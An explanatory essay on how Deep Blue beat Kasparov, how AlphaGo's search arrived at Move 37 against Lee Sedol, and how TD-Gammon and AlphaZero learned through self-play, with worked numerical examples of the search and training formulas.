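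Automatic methods played a small part. One tool looked for features whose weights did not settle, which suggested that the features needed redesigning. Another adjusted the weights for the pawns sheltering the king by learning from experts' moves, much as Samuel's later program had learned from master games. Its results showed that the team's own weights were systematically too low, so the team raised them before the 1997 match. There is some evidence that this improved Deep Blue's play.

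### Openings and endgames

Grandmasters also supplied moves directly. Benjamin, with help from three others, wrote an opening book of about 4,000 positions, each with a recommended move that Deep Blue had checked overnight. They chose openings that suited the machine and prepared especially for Kasparov's favourites. Deep Blue used none of that special preparation in 1997, because Kasparov avoided his usual openings.

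When a game went beyond its opening book, Deep Blue consulted a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. It gave each move a bonus or penalty based on how often grandmasters had played it, how strong those players were, how recently they had played it and how well it had worked. The bonus could reach half a pawn. If one move scored far above the rest, Deep Blue could play it without searching. In the second game of 1997, its first nine moves came from the book and the next eight from the database, so people had in effect chosen its first 17 moves.

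For the endgame, Deep Blue had tables covering every position with five or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns, and some positions with six. The tables recorded whether a position was lost for a given side. They made little difference against Kasparov, since only one game in 1997 came close to needing them.

### The two matches

The first match took place in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion under tournament conditions. Kasparov won the second by exploiting chess programs' tendency to take pawns. David Levy, a chess master who had beaten earlier programs, told the Los Angeles Times in *Kasparov Bedevils Deep Blue With First Win* that Kasparov's plan "extended beyond the computer's horizon". The score was level after four games, and Kasparov then won the last two.

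Hsu concluded that speed was not enough. In the slides for his talk *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, he described Deep Thought as a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches, where a human opponent has time to learn a machine's weaknesses. The team spent most of the next year on the evaluation function and left the code for coordinating the chips largely alone.

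The rematch took place in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) described each game soon afterwards. Schaeffer, a computer scientist, later examined the Nealey game.

| Game | Result | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov won | He gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and his pawns decided the endgame |
| 2 | Deep Blue won | Kasparov played passively and resigned in a position he could have drawn |
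| 3 | Draw | Kasparov had the better position but gave up a pawn and never came close to winning |
| 4 | Draw | Kasparov missed at least one win |
| 5 | Draw | Kasparov had the advantage, but Deep Blue escaped by checking his king repeatedly |
| 6 | Deep Blue won | Kasparov made a well-known opening mistake on move 7 and resigned after move 19 |

Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess overall but missed his chances. They also thought he had prepared badly. He had refused to believe that Deep Blue could play much better than the commercial programs of the time, and in their view he handicapped himself by choosing openings he had little experience with.

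One explanation for Kasparov's mistake in game 6 is that he played two moves in the wrong order. According to the Cape Argus (2024), Hsu's later book says the move was part of Kasparov's preparation. Either way, the game that decided the match reveals little about how well Deep Blue judged positions.

### The dispute over game 2

By move 36 of the second game, Deep Blue had a strong position. Its queen could have invaded at once and won two pawns, as other programs of the time chose to do, but Kasparov's pieces would then have become active. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and moved its bishop to e4, where it blocked the pawn advance that Kasparov needed.

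Kasparov could not believe that a machine had found the bishop move in game 2, and after game 3 he suggested that people might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue. He had resigned game 2 when he could have brought his queen to e3 and aimed for a draw by endless checks. Neither he nor the machine had found this option during the game, but he argued that a program capable of the bishop move should not have missed an easy draw.

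Schaeffer and Plaat thought any chess programmer would see why Deep Blue rejected the queen move it had first preferred. The move's score fell as the search went deeper, and the program spent about 15 minutes, instead of the usual three, finding something better. Its designers had allowed it extra time whenever the score of its best move dropped by 15 hundredths of a pawn or more. Deep Blue could search deeply enough to find the drawbacks of taking the pawns, but the checks at the end of the game were a few ply too deep. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) prints the machine's log for its final move, which shows that after a 12-ply search Deep Blue still rated itself more than a pawn and a half ahead.

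Kasparov asked for printouts of the program's analysis, but the team refused during the match. Benjamin later explained that nobody would expect a human player to reveal his thinking halfway through. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) reports that IBM gave Kasparov the printouts the day after the match, but Kasparov wrote in *Time* that month that he still did not have the complete set. IBM published the full logs in 2000. By then it had dismantled the machine and turned down a rematch, so nobody could run the position on Deep Blue again.

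For some years, Kasparov's supporters could cite other programs' analysis to support their case. Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, had two leading programs analyse the position, one for a day and the other for two, and neither chose the pawn exchange. Campbell had said the year before that modern programs could reproduce practically every move Deep Blue had made, given enough time, so this move may have been an exception.

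Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, found that three of the best programs, Houdini, Stockfish and Komodo, all chose the exchange. The queen move was also good as long as White followed it with the bishop move and left the pawns alone, so the choice that had shaken Kasparov mattered less than he and many commentators had believed.

Agreement among later programs proves only that a machine can find the moves. The logs are better evidence that Deep Blue found them itself, because they record the lines it was considering. A reader replying to Silver objected that IBM could have altered the logs before publication, though there is no evidence that it did. The missed draw also counts against the accusation. A grandmaster secretly guiding the machine would have had good reason to check the final position, although Kasparov's own failure to find the draw shows that a very strong player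 could miss it.

### Depth or judgement

The logs partly show how Deep Blue found its good moves. On move 26 of game 2 it pushed a pawn to f4, opening a second front while Kasparov was tied down on the other side of the board. The British grandmaster John Nunn called this stunning for a computer, and none of the home programs he tried found it within tournament time limits. Deep Blue already preferred the move at 8 ply, in less than a second. At 10 ply it briefly rated a bishop move 0.04 of a pawn higher, then changed back. Greater depth hardly affected the decision, so the choice probably came mostly from the evaluation function. Ten moves later, by contrast, Deep Blue needed a long search to find the move it preferred to taking the pawns.

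In early 1997 Hsu tested a single chip that a hardware fault had slowed to between 7 and 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a PC. It won all ten games it played against two of the top commercial programs. A program only 200 rating points stronger than its opponents would be expected to score 76%, and would win ten in a row about 6% of the time. The chip had no advantage in speed, so it must have been evaluating positions better, choosing better lines to search, or both. Hsu warned against reading too much into the result, because the chip kept exploiting the same few weaknesses in its opponents.

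Deep Blue's improvement between the two matches also came more from better evaluation of positions than from deeper search. With well-ordered moves, each extra ply multiplies the work by about √30, or 5.5, so doubling the speed adds only about 0.4 of a ply. That could hardly account for the change in Deep Blue's play, which Schaeffer and Plaat attributed largely to the new evaluation function.

Search depth also mattered, because it made up for much of the great deal that the evaluation function missed. Campbell remembered finding serious programming errors that had barely affected the machine's play because it was searching so many positions. The team also kept seeing moves that looked like bugs, then finding after long investigation that every alternative lost. In those cases, Deep Blue had searched further ahead than they had. IBM's engineers needed both deep search and a better evaluation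 function to beat Kasparov. A fast machine with the 1996 function had lost to him, and nothing suggests that the 1997 function would have beaten him at a human's search depth.

By Ashby's test, Deep Blue easily beat its designers, since none of them played near its level. Whether it outplayed them is arguable and depends partly on who counts as a designer. Its formula contained more chess knowledge than Hsu had, and perhaps more than Campbell had. Much of that knowledge came from Benjamin and the other grandmasters, who struggled to put their intuition into terms the team could program. The formula probably didn't judge positions better than they did. The team reported no games in which Deep Blue could look only as far ahead as its human opponent, as Ashby's test requires.

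Campbell doubted that search and knowledge could be separated so neatly. Deciding which lines to search more deeply takes knowledge of chess, and in Deep Blue that knowledge was part of the search. Campbell and colleagues, who built the machine, wrote that the victory "was not the result of any one factor", and named the large search capacity, the uneven search and the complex evaluation function as critical. They gave smaller roles to the game database, to the endgame tables and to the tuning of the weights, which they considered far from finished. IBM's history of the project, *Deep Blue*, instead attributes the machine's skill to "brute force computing power".

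## How AlphaGo came to play Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules take a few minutes to learn, yet 19 years passed between Deep Blue's victory at chess and the first win by a program over one of the world's best Go players.

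### Why Deep Blue's method failed at Go

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper in which DeepMind described AlphaGo, gives a typical Go position about 250 legal moves and a typical game about 150 ply. Its lead author, David Silver, is not the Silver who analysed Deep Blue's games. These figures imply a full game tree of about 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, sequences of moves, compared with Shannon's estimate of 10¹²⁰ for chess.

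Pruning doesn't make the method practical for Go. Even with perfect move ordering, a 12-ply search has to score about 5 × 10¹⁴ positions. At Deep Blue's speed this would take about 45 days, compared with about 12 seconds for the same depth in chess. Twelve ply is also a short way to look ahead in Go, where a stone can become important a hundred moves after a player places it.

Scoring the positions was at least as hard. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting the pieces. In Go all stones have the same value, as SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* explains, and the lead depends on which groups of stones will survive and which will connect. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the principles of good play "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess", in a passage reproduced in *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

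Programs made better progress after 2006, when Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search. The program judges a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting how many each side wins. A finished game is easy to score, so nobody has to write a formula for what a good position looks like. Programs using this method reached the level of strong amateurs. They also beat top professionals, but only with a head start of four stones. In 2014, Coulom guessed that it might take ten years for a computer to win without a head start, but it took about a year and a half.

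### Learning from human games

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks to it. A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights, arranged in layers. Each layer of AlphaGo's networks combined information from small patches of the board, so later layers could respond to larger patterns.

The first was a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, and set aside a million of the positions for testing. The players ranked from 6 to 9 dan on the server, the top of its amateur scale. (Dan grades rank strong players, and professionals have a separate set.) For each position, the training adjusted the weights to raise

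log p(a | s),

where s is the position, a is the move the human chose and p is the probability the network gave it. The network was learning to predict what one of these players would do, whether or not the move was any good.

The network picked the human's move in 57% of the test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier network. The designers gave it 48 grids as input, which recorded the positions of the stones and also such things as how recently each stone had been played, how many empty points surrounded each group and whether certain forced captures would work. A version given only the positions of the stones reached 47.6%, and AlphaGo using that version won 15% of its games against AlphaGo using the standard one.

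DeepMind also trained a much cruder policy for finishing games quickly. It predicted only 24% of human moves, but it chose a move in 2 millionths of a second, while the network needed 3 thousandths.

### Practice against earlier versions

A network that can predict strong amateurs' moves can't necessarily beat them, so DeepMind made a copy of the policy network and improved it by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training made every move by the winner slightly more likely and every move by the loser slightly less likely. Good moves in lost games therefore also became less likely, an error that averages out only over a great many games. The network played 1.28 million games in a day.

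Samuel's Alpha always played against Beta, the latest version to earn that role. Silver and colleagues instead drew opponents from a pool of past versions, so that the network would not just learn to exploit its current version. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the one that imitated humans. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier networks, trained only on human moves, had won 11% against Pachi.

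The next step was to train a value network to serve as the evaluation function that Go programs had always lacked. The network takes a position and estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A value of +0.5 means a 75% chance of winning.

DeepMind first tried to train the value network on the KGS games, but each game supplied many nearly identical positions with the same result, and the network memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million new games and used one position from each. The imitation network played the opening moves, the program made one legal move at random, and the stronger self-play network finished the game for both sides. The value network was trained on the position just after the random move and the final result. Its error was now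 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones, so it was no longer memorising.

As a side effect, the random move put positions into the training data that sensible players would seldom reach, which gave the network some basis for judging them. The network learned to estimate who would win if the self-play network took over both sides, which is only a stand-in for the result with perfect play.

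### How the search chooses where to look

During a game, AlphaGo builds its tree through a long series of simulations. Each has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, choosing a move at each position by the rule below.
2. At the edge of the tree it may add a new position, once a line has had enough visits (40 in the published version). The policy network gives each legal move there a probability.
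3. It evaluates the position it has reached in two ways, with the value network and with one quick game played to the end by the crude policy. It averages the two results.
4. It carries this value back up the line and updates the average value of every move along it.

The selection rule is to take the move a with the highest

Q(s, a) + u(s, a).

Q is the average value of all the simulations that have gone through the move so far, from the point of view of the player making it. The second term is a bonus for moves that look plausible but have had little attention:

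u(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

P(s, a) is the policy network's probability for move a in position s, also called the prior. N(s, a) is the number of visits to that move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c, which DeepMind set to 5, controls how much the program explores. At first, the search chooses moves mainly by their priors. As a move collects visits, its bonus shrinks and the search relies more on the move's average value.

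The rule applies to the opponent's moves too, so simulations concentrate on the opponent's best replies. With enough simulations, the averages approach the values that minimax would give. When its time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a few outliers can distort an average more easily than a count.

Silver and colleagues took the search's prior move probabilities from the network trained to imitate humans, although the self-play network was the stronger player. AlphaGo played better that way, presumably because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas training to win favours a single best move. The search therefore began each turn biased towards moves a human would be likely to play.

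DeepMind removed AlphaGo's parts one at a time and rated each resulting version to see what each part contributed. Each version ran on a single machine with at most five seconds per move. For comparison, Crazy Stone, the strongest other program in the tournament, was rated 1,929.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without the quick games | 2,177 |
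| With a simple pattern-based policy in place of the policy network | 2,077 |
| Imitation network alone, with no search | 1,517 |

The bottom row is close to a measure of judgement without calculation, which neither Samuel nor the Deep Blue team reported. The imitation network alone was rated higher than Pachi, which had a rating of 1,298, but adding search and evaluation raised the network's rating by almost 1,400 points.

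### How a 1-in-10,000 move can win the search

Since the priors favour human moves, a move that humans almost never play starts at a severe disadvantage. Suppose Black has a familiar move A with a prior of 0.5 and a strange move X with a prior of 0.0001. The average value of A has settled at +0.10, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning, and an untried move is given a value of 0. These numbers are invented, apart from c = 5. The example leaves out all other moves and an adjustment AlphaGo makes to the network's probabilities before using them.

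| Simulations so far | Visits to A | A: value + bonus | Visits to X | X: value + bonus | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.10 + 0.248 = 0.348 | 0 | 0 + 0.005 = 0.005 | A |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125 | 0 | 0 + 0.050 = 0.050 | A |
| 49,500 | 49,500 | 0.10 + 0.011 = 0.111 | 0 | 0 + 0.111 = 0.111 | X, very narrowly |
| 49,501 | 49,500 | 0.10 + 0.011 = 0.111 | 1 | 0.15 + 0.056 = 0.206 | X |
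| 50,500 | 49,500 | 0.10 + 0.011 = 0.111 | 1,000 | 0.20 + 0.000 = 0.200 | X |
| 99,001 | 49,500 | 0.10 + 0.016 = 0.116 | 49,501 | 0.25 + 0.000 = 0.250 | X |

The program does not try X for nearly 50,000 simulations, whereas it would have first visited a move with a prior of 1 in 10 on the sixth simulation. But the bonus for X grows with the square root of the total number of simulations, and eventually lifts X above the score of A. The first visit returns +0.15, which is better than A, so the program visits X again. After that the bonus for X nearly disappears, and further visits depend almost entirely on the move's value. More simulations try White's replies without finding a good one, and the average value of X rises to +0.25. Once X has more visits than A, the program will play it.

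The search keeps favoring X only if its average value stays high. If White had a strong answer, the simulations would find it, X's average would drop, and the search would return to A. A low value on the first visit can also delay the next one. If the first visit had returned +0.02, the program would not have tried X again until about 122,000 simulations.

The choice of move also depends on how long the search runs. If the search had stopped at 49,000, AlphaGo would have played A without examining X. If it had stopped at 90,000, X would have had the better average, but A would still have had the most visits. To guard against this, the match version searched longer whenever the two measures disagreed.

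### From Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, who was ranked 2 dan and had won the European championship in each of the previous three years. They played in October 2015, with AlphaGo running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo won all five formal games. Fan won two of five faster, informal games, which both sides had agreed beforehand would not count toward the match. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap.

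Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. It made up for this by choosing the positions more intelligently and judging them more precisely, which they thought was perhaps closer to how people play.

Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, concluded from the program's games against Fan that it played like a top amateur. In *8 years later*, Lee recalled expecting an easy victory. But DeepMind had five months to train the program further, and the version he played in Seoul in March 2016 differed from the one in the published paper.

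DeepMind described the differences only afterwards, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues on the later program AlphaGo Zero. The match version had larger networks that had trained for longer. It ran on 48 of Google's own chips for neural networks, which let it evaluate positions faster. Its value network had learned from quick games played by the full AlphaGo program, including its search, instead of by the policy network alone. DeepMind repeated this process several times, so that each round of training used games by a stronger player.

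In DeepMind's later tests, the version that played Lee had an Elo rating of 3,739, and the version that beat Fan had a rating of 3,144. A gap of 595 points predicts that the stronger side will win about 97% of games. Lee may have underestimated the program he had studied, but even an accurate estimate would have been a poor guide to the version he faced. He lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the fifth.

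### Game two

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, on 10 March. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), which the computer scientist Kenneth Regan wrote during the match, describes the position. Lee had just placed a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge, to claim territory on that side. Michael Redmond, the professional commentating in English, thought a more normal reply would be P7, which supports Black's stones in the lower right. AlphaGo instead played P10, on the fifth line.

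Go players call this kind of move a shoulder hit. It places a stone diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, and presses the enemy towards the edge. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun describes it as a way to hold back an opponent's area before it can grow. Players knew the technique but did not use it at such a moment. Territory near the edges is the easiest to secure, and pressing from as far out as the fifth line seems to give the opponent too much of it. Regan first thought it was a beginner's move, since White could now secure the whole right side by playing Q10.

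Redmond suspected somebody had transmitted the move incorrectly. Lee left his chair while his clock was running, and by Regan's account he used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before replying. The new stone also had influence towards the centre and the top of the board, and Lee felt he had to defend there with P11 rather than take the territory with Q10. Late in the game, AlphaGo pushed his position on the right back two rows from where a wall starting at Q10 would have stood. By then Lee was down to one minute per move, and he lost on move 211.

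In a remark quoted in Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, Lee Sedol said he had thought the program was merely a machine calculating probabilities until he saw Move 37, and added, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

### What the 1 in 10,000 measures

The best-known fact about Move 37 is its probability of 1 in 10,000. This was the prior for P10, the probability that the network trained on human games assigned to the move before the search began. Regan traced the figure to the broadcast of the third game, which opened with a member of the AlphaGo team explaining how the move had come about.

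The figure is therefore an estimate of how likely a strong human player was to choose P10 in that position. The probability that AlphaGo would play the move depended on the whole search, which only started from the prior. Google DeepMind now describes the move as one with "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", which could easily be misread to mean that AlphaGo itself was unlikely to play it, or that it took a gamble and was lucky.

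The figure also doesn't measure how good the move was, since most terrible moves have tiny priors too. If the network gave 98% of the probability to the ten likeliest moves in a position with 250, the other 240 would average about 1 in 12,000 each, and nearly all of them would have low priors because they were bad. P10 stood out because the search rated it above the familiar moves despite its low prior. Google DeepMind gives the same figure for Lee's Move 78 in game four, which helped him to his only win.

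The estimate, in its published version, also applies to strong players on an online server, and Lee's peers might have chosen differently. The network's first choice was correct 57% of the time, but that is little evidence of whether moves it rated at 1 in 10,000 were played that often. Even if the estimate is exactly right, such players would choose P10 once in every 10,000 times they faced the position, so it does not fully support the commentators' near-unanimous view that no human would play it.

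### How good the move was

In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), an essay for the match's tenth anniversary, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis calls Move 37 decisive. He writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Regan, writing the day after the game, thought the move had not won it. Expert commentators believed Lee had been ahead for several stretches afterwards, and Regan compared the move to the blow to Kasparov's confidence in 1997. But AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage in the last part of the game, and Regan wondered who except AlphaGo could check the human opinions.

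The later AlphaGo Zero beat the version that played Lee by 100 games to none, so the match version's evaluation of its own moves is far from conclusive. Go Magic, a Go school, notes in its review of the match that AlphaGo, then at an early stage of its development, sometimes missed opportunities that modern programs find. A proper test of Move 37 would use a much stronger program to compare Black's estimated chances after P10 and after P7. Neither Hassabis nor Google DeepMind gives such a comparison when praising the move. They rely on the result of the game and the admiration of professionals, but AlphaGo might well have beaten Lee with P7 too.

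Move 37 was playable, since AlphaGo won with it against one of the best players in the world, and AlphaGo's search ranked it above the alternatives. This evidence does not establish that it was the best move on the board.

### A new idea or an ordinary search

Hassabis said Move 37 showed "incredible foresight" and proved that the program could go beyond imitating experts and find entirely new strategies. His claim about imitation is well supported, because the network that imitated people gave the move, at P10, a probability of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway, so something other than imitation must have determined the choice.

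One move can't show that AlphaGo found "entirely new strategies." Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a standard technique, and was new only in where and when AlphaGo used it. It is also doubtful that the program foresaw what role the stone would play a hundred moves later. Its search did include quick games played to the end, but the policy that chose the moves in those games matched human moves only a quarter of the time. The value network produced a single number and no plan. It seems more likely that AlphaGo had learned that stones like this one tend to help, without working out how this one would.

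Sarah Dean teaches reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) at Cornell University. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), she describes AlphaGo as a combination of fairly standard methods, most of them familiar to students in her class. The new idea was to add learned networks to a type of search that Go programs already used. Dean basically agrees with a DeepMind engineer who, in a documentary about the match, called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program".

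Dean means that the recipe is simple, but the weights it produced are complicated, and nobody at DeepMind could have predicted Move 37 by inspecting them. An ordinary procedure can produce a move that its designers would never have considered if it has learned something they don't know.

In the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) tried to work out where AlphaGo had learned the move. Bailey reasoned that the move needed a very high value to overcome its tiny prior probability. The policy used to finish games quickly had been trained on human moves, so Bailey concluded that the high value must have come from the value network, and therefore from self-play. Bailey would have been more surprised if AlphaGo, after millions of practice games, had mastered only the kinds of moves people already played.

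Self-play is the most likely source, but the argument doesn't rule out others. A policy that imitates humans may never choose P10 but still win most of the games it plays out from the resulting position. The search could also have found that the move was good by looking ahead to more familiar positions. Silver and colleagues published separate scores from the value network and the quick games for one position from an informal game against Fan Hui. The same scores for Move 37 would show which of them rated P10 above other moves, and by how much.

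Bailey also concluded, surely correctly, that the move was not inevitable. A second AlphaGo, trained on different random games, might have evaluated the position differently. Even the same program might have chosen another move if run again, since chance affects the quick games and the program evaluates each position in a randomly chosen rotation or reflection. Bailey was less sure whether the search was bound to consider P10. Under the published rule, the search would eventually have tried it, because the bonus for an unvisited move keeps growing, but a search that ended too soon could have missed it.

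Hassabis and Dean can both be right, because Hassabis is comparing the move with what people had played before, while Dean is describing how the program arrived at it. Whether the move was creative depends on what "creative" means. Bailey was happy to use the word for sampling from probability distributions. Despite his praise, Hassabis has a stricter standard for true invention. He would want a system to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, whereas AlphaGo could only choose among the legal moves of a game that people had given it.

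## How AlphaZero learned from games against itself

AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from its own. More than twenty years earlier, a backgammon program called TD-Gammon had become a strong player without studying any human games. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, wrote it to find out what a neural network could learn from results that arrive only at the end of a game.

### TD-Gammon

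Backgammon is a race between two sets of checkers, and dice decide how far the players may move. The dice make deep search impractical, so a strong program has to judge positions well. As Tesauro explained in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), there are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so every extra ply multiplies the number of positions by several hundred, compared with 30 or 40 in chess.

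TD-Gammon's network took in the number of checkers at each location and estimated each side's chances of winning a single or a double stake. It chose the moves for both players. Its weights were random at first, so it played randomly, and early games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60.

After each move t, the program changed the network's weights by

α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) × ∇Y(k), summed over k from 1 to t.

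Y(t) is the network's estimate at move t, so the term in square brackets serves the same purpose as Samuel's delta. ∇Y(k) measures how much a small change in each weight would have altered the estimate at move k, and α keeps the weight updates small. λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. If λ is 0.5, the estimate from three moves earlier gets an eighth of the correction. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the later estimate. These results kept TD-Gammon's learning tied to the aim of the game, whereas Samuel had to fix the sign of the piece advantage by hand to do this in his program.

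After 200,000 games, the best of these networks played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input, and the new version far surpassed every previous backgammon program. The versions that became famous therefore learned by self-play but also used some human knowledge.

In 1991 TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. A later version lost by a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Experts changed their openings because of TD-Gammon. For 30 years, nearly all of them had made the same risky move with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, which had almost completely replaced the old one by 1995.

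Kit Woolsey, one of the world's ten best players, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games and concluded that its positional judgement was far better than his own. He thought humans did better only in technical positions where they could calculate the answer. Woolsey hadn't designed the program, but his comparison is close to the one Ashby's test requires, because TD-Gammon looked no more than two ply ahead and won by judgement.

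### Why chess and Go took longer

Tesauro doubted that the method would work as well in chess or Go, partly because they have no dice. Dice force a program to play through a wide variety of positions. Without them, a program that practises against itself may keep repeating a narrow range of games and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against its own play. Dice also help bring even random games to an end, whereas random players in other games might play on indefinitely and never produce a result to learn from.

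Chess positions are also harder to score than backgammon positions. A small change in a chess position can turn a win into a loss, as Ashby's example of the rook showed, while in backgammon it usually makes only a small difference to the chance of winning. TD-Gammon also had an easy start, because adding up the good and bad features of a backgammon position is enough to play better than a typical beginner. Tesauro guessed that a chess program using such a sum, based only on where the pieces stand, might play worse than a beginner.

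Later results mostly supported his view. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first paper on AlphaZero, reviewed earlier chess programs that learned. NeuroChess, from 1995, won 13% of its games against the free program GnuChess. Meep started from random weights, trained by self-play and beat international masters (the rank below grandmaster) in 13 games out of 15, but people had chosen the features it used. All the programs in the review relied on alpha-beta search. In Go, two self-play programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level.

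### The training loop

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and AlphaZero two months later. Each program uses a single neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player to move. The original AlphaGo had used separate networks for these two tasks.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The program plays games against itself, starting with random weights. At each turn it runs a Monte Carlo tree search guided by the network, with 800 simulations in AlphaZero and 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero. The search chooses lines by AlphaGo's rule, but it scores new positions with the network alone and plays no quick games to the end.
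2. The program turns the visits into probabilities, π. A move with 60% of the visits gets a π of 0.6. AlphaZero picks its move at random according to these probabilities, so it sometimes tries its second or third choice.
3. When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win, −1 if that player lost and 0 for a draw.
4. The training adjusts the weights so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The next games use the new weights.

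The formula that the training tries to make as small as possible, called the loss, is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term measures how wrong the predicted result was. If the network predicted +0.1 and the player won, the term is 0.9² = 0.81. If it had predicted −0.9 instead, the term would be 3.61, so confident mistakes count for much more.

The second term is a sum over all legal moves a. It is large when the network gives a low probability to a move that the search visited often, and smallest when p equals π.

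In the third term, θ stands for all the network's weights and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The term discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. The constant c was only 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero.

Both programs also needed a source of randomness to replace dice. In addition to AlphaZero's random choice of moves, both programs added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search would consider some unlikely moves. The designers set a maximum length so that every game would end. When a game reached that limit, the program scored the board in Go and counted the game as a draw in chess and shogi.

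### One round with numbers

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The numbers below are invented, but the visit counts follow AlphaGo's selection rule with c = 5 and 800 simulations.

| Move | p before training | Average value in the search | Visits | π | p after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.10 | 296 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.30 | 480 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.20 | 24 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

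The network preferred A, but the search found that B led to better positions and gave it most of the visits. The network also predicted a result of +0.10, and the player went on to win, so z is +1. Leaving out the penalty on large weights, the loss is

0.81 − (0.37 log 0.60 + 0.60 log 0.30 + 0.03 log 0.10) = 0.81 + 0.98 = 1.79.

One adjustment moves the probabilities to those in the last column and the predicted result to +0.20. The loss falls to 0.64 + 0.86 = 1.50. Real adjustments are much smaller, and AlphaZero based each one on 4,096 positions because a change that helps in one position can hurt in another.

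If the same position comes up again and the average values are unchanged, B will start the search with a probability of 0.42 instead of 0.30. It will then get about 555 of the 800 visits, so its new target will be 0.69. The target moves further towards B because the network guiding the search has improved.

If the player had lost the game, the training would have lowered the value estimate v but still made move B more likely. AlphaGo's self-play training had penalised good moves in lost games. AlphaZero's search evaluates the moves in each position separately from the game's result, so the network can learn a good move from a lost game.

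### Why the search can teach the network

The network evaluates a position without looking ahead. The search applies the same network to hundreds of positions that might follow and combines the results. For instance, the network may rate a move highly even though it loses a piece, yet correctly evaluate the position after the loss. The search detects the loss by looking a few moves ahead, and training then adjusts the network to avoid the move without a search.

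Search can make the network play much better. In Silver and colleagues' tests of the finished AlphaGo Zero, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Searches during training took only about 0.4 seconds, so the improvement was probably smaller there.

At first the network's values are random, so searching with them doesn't help much. But the rules determine the result of every finished game. The network can learn from these results to judge positions near the end of a game, and the search can then use those judgements to choose better moves earlier. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its play reflected the basics of territory and of which groups of stones would survive. It learned much later about ladders, which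 are long capturing sequences that beginners meet in their first lessons.

The search can be wrong. If the network wrongly evaluates a kind of position that rarely occurs in its own games, training provides few results to correct the error, and the search may repeat it because it relies on the same network.

### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

The first AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. It beat that version 100–0 using four of Google's chips, while the older program used 48. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and played 29 million games.

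AlphaGo Zero's main opponent was AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. Master used the same training method and search, but it had started by learning from human games and used hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 games to 11.

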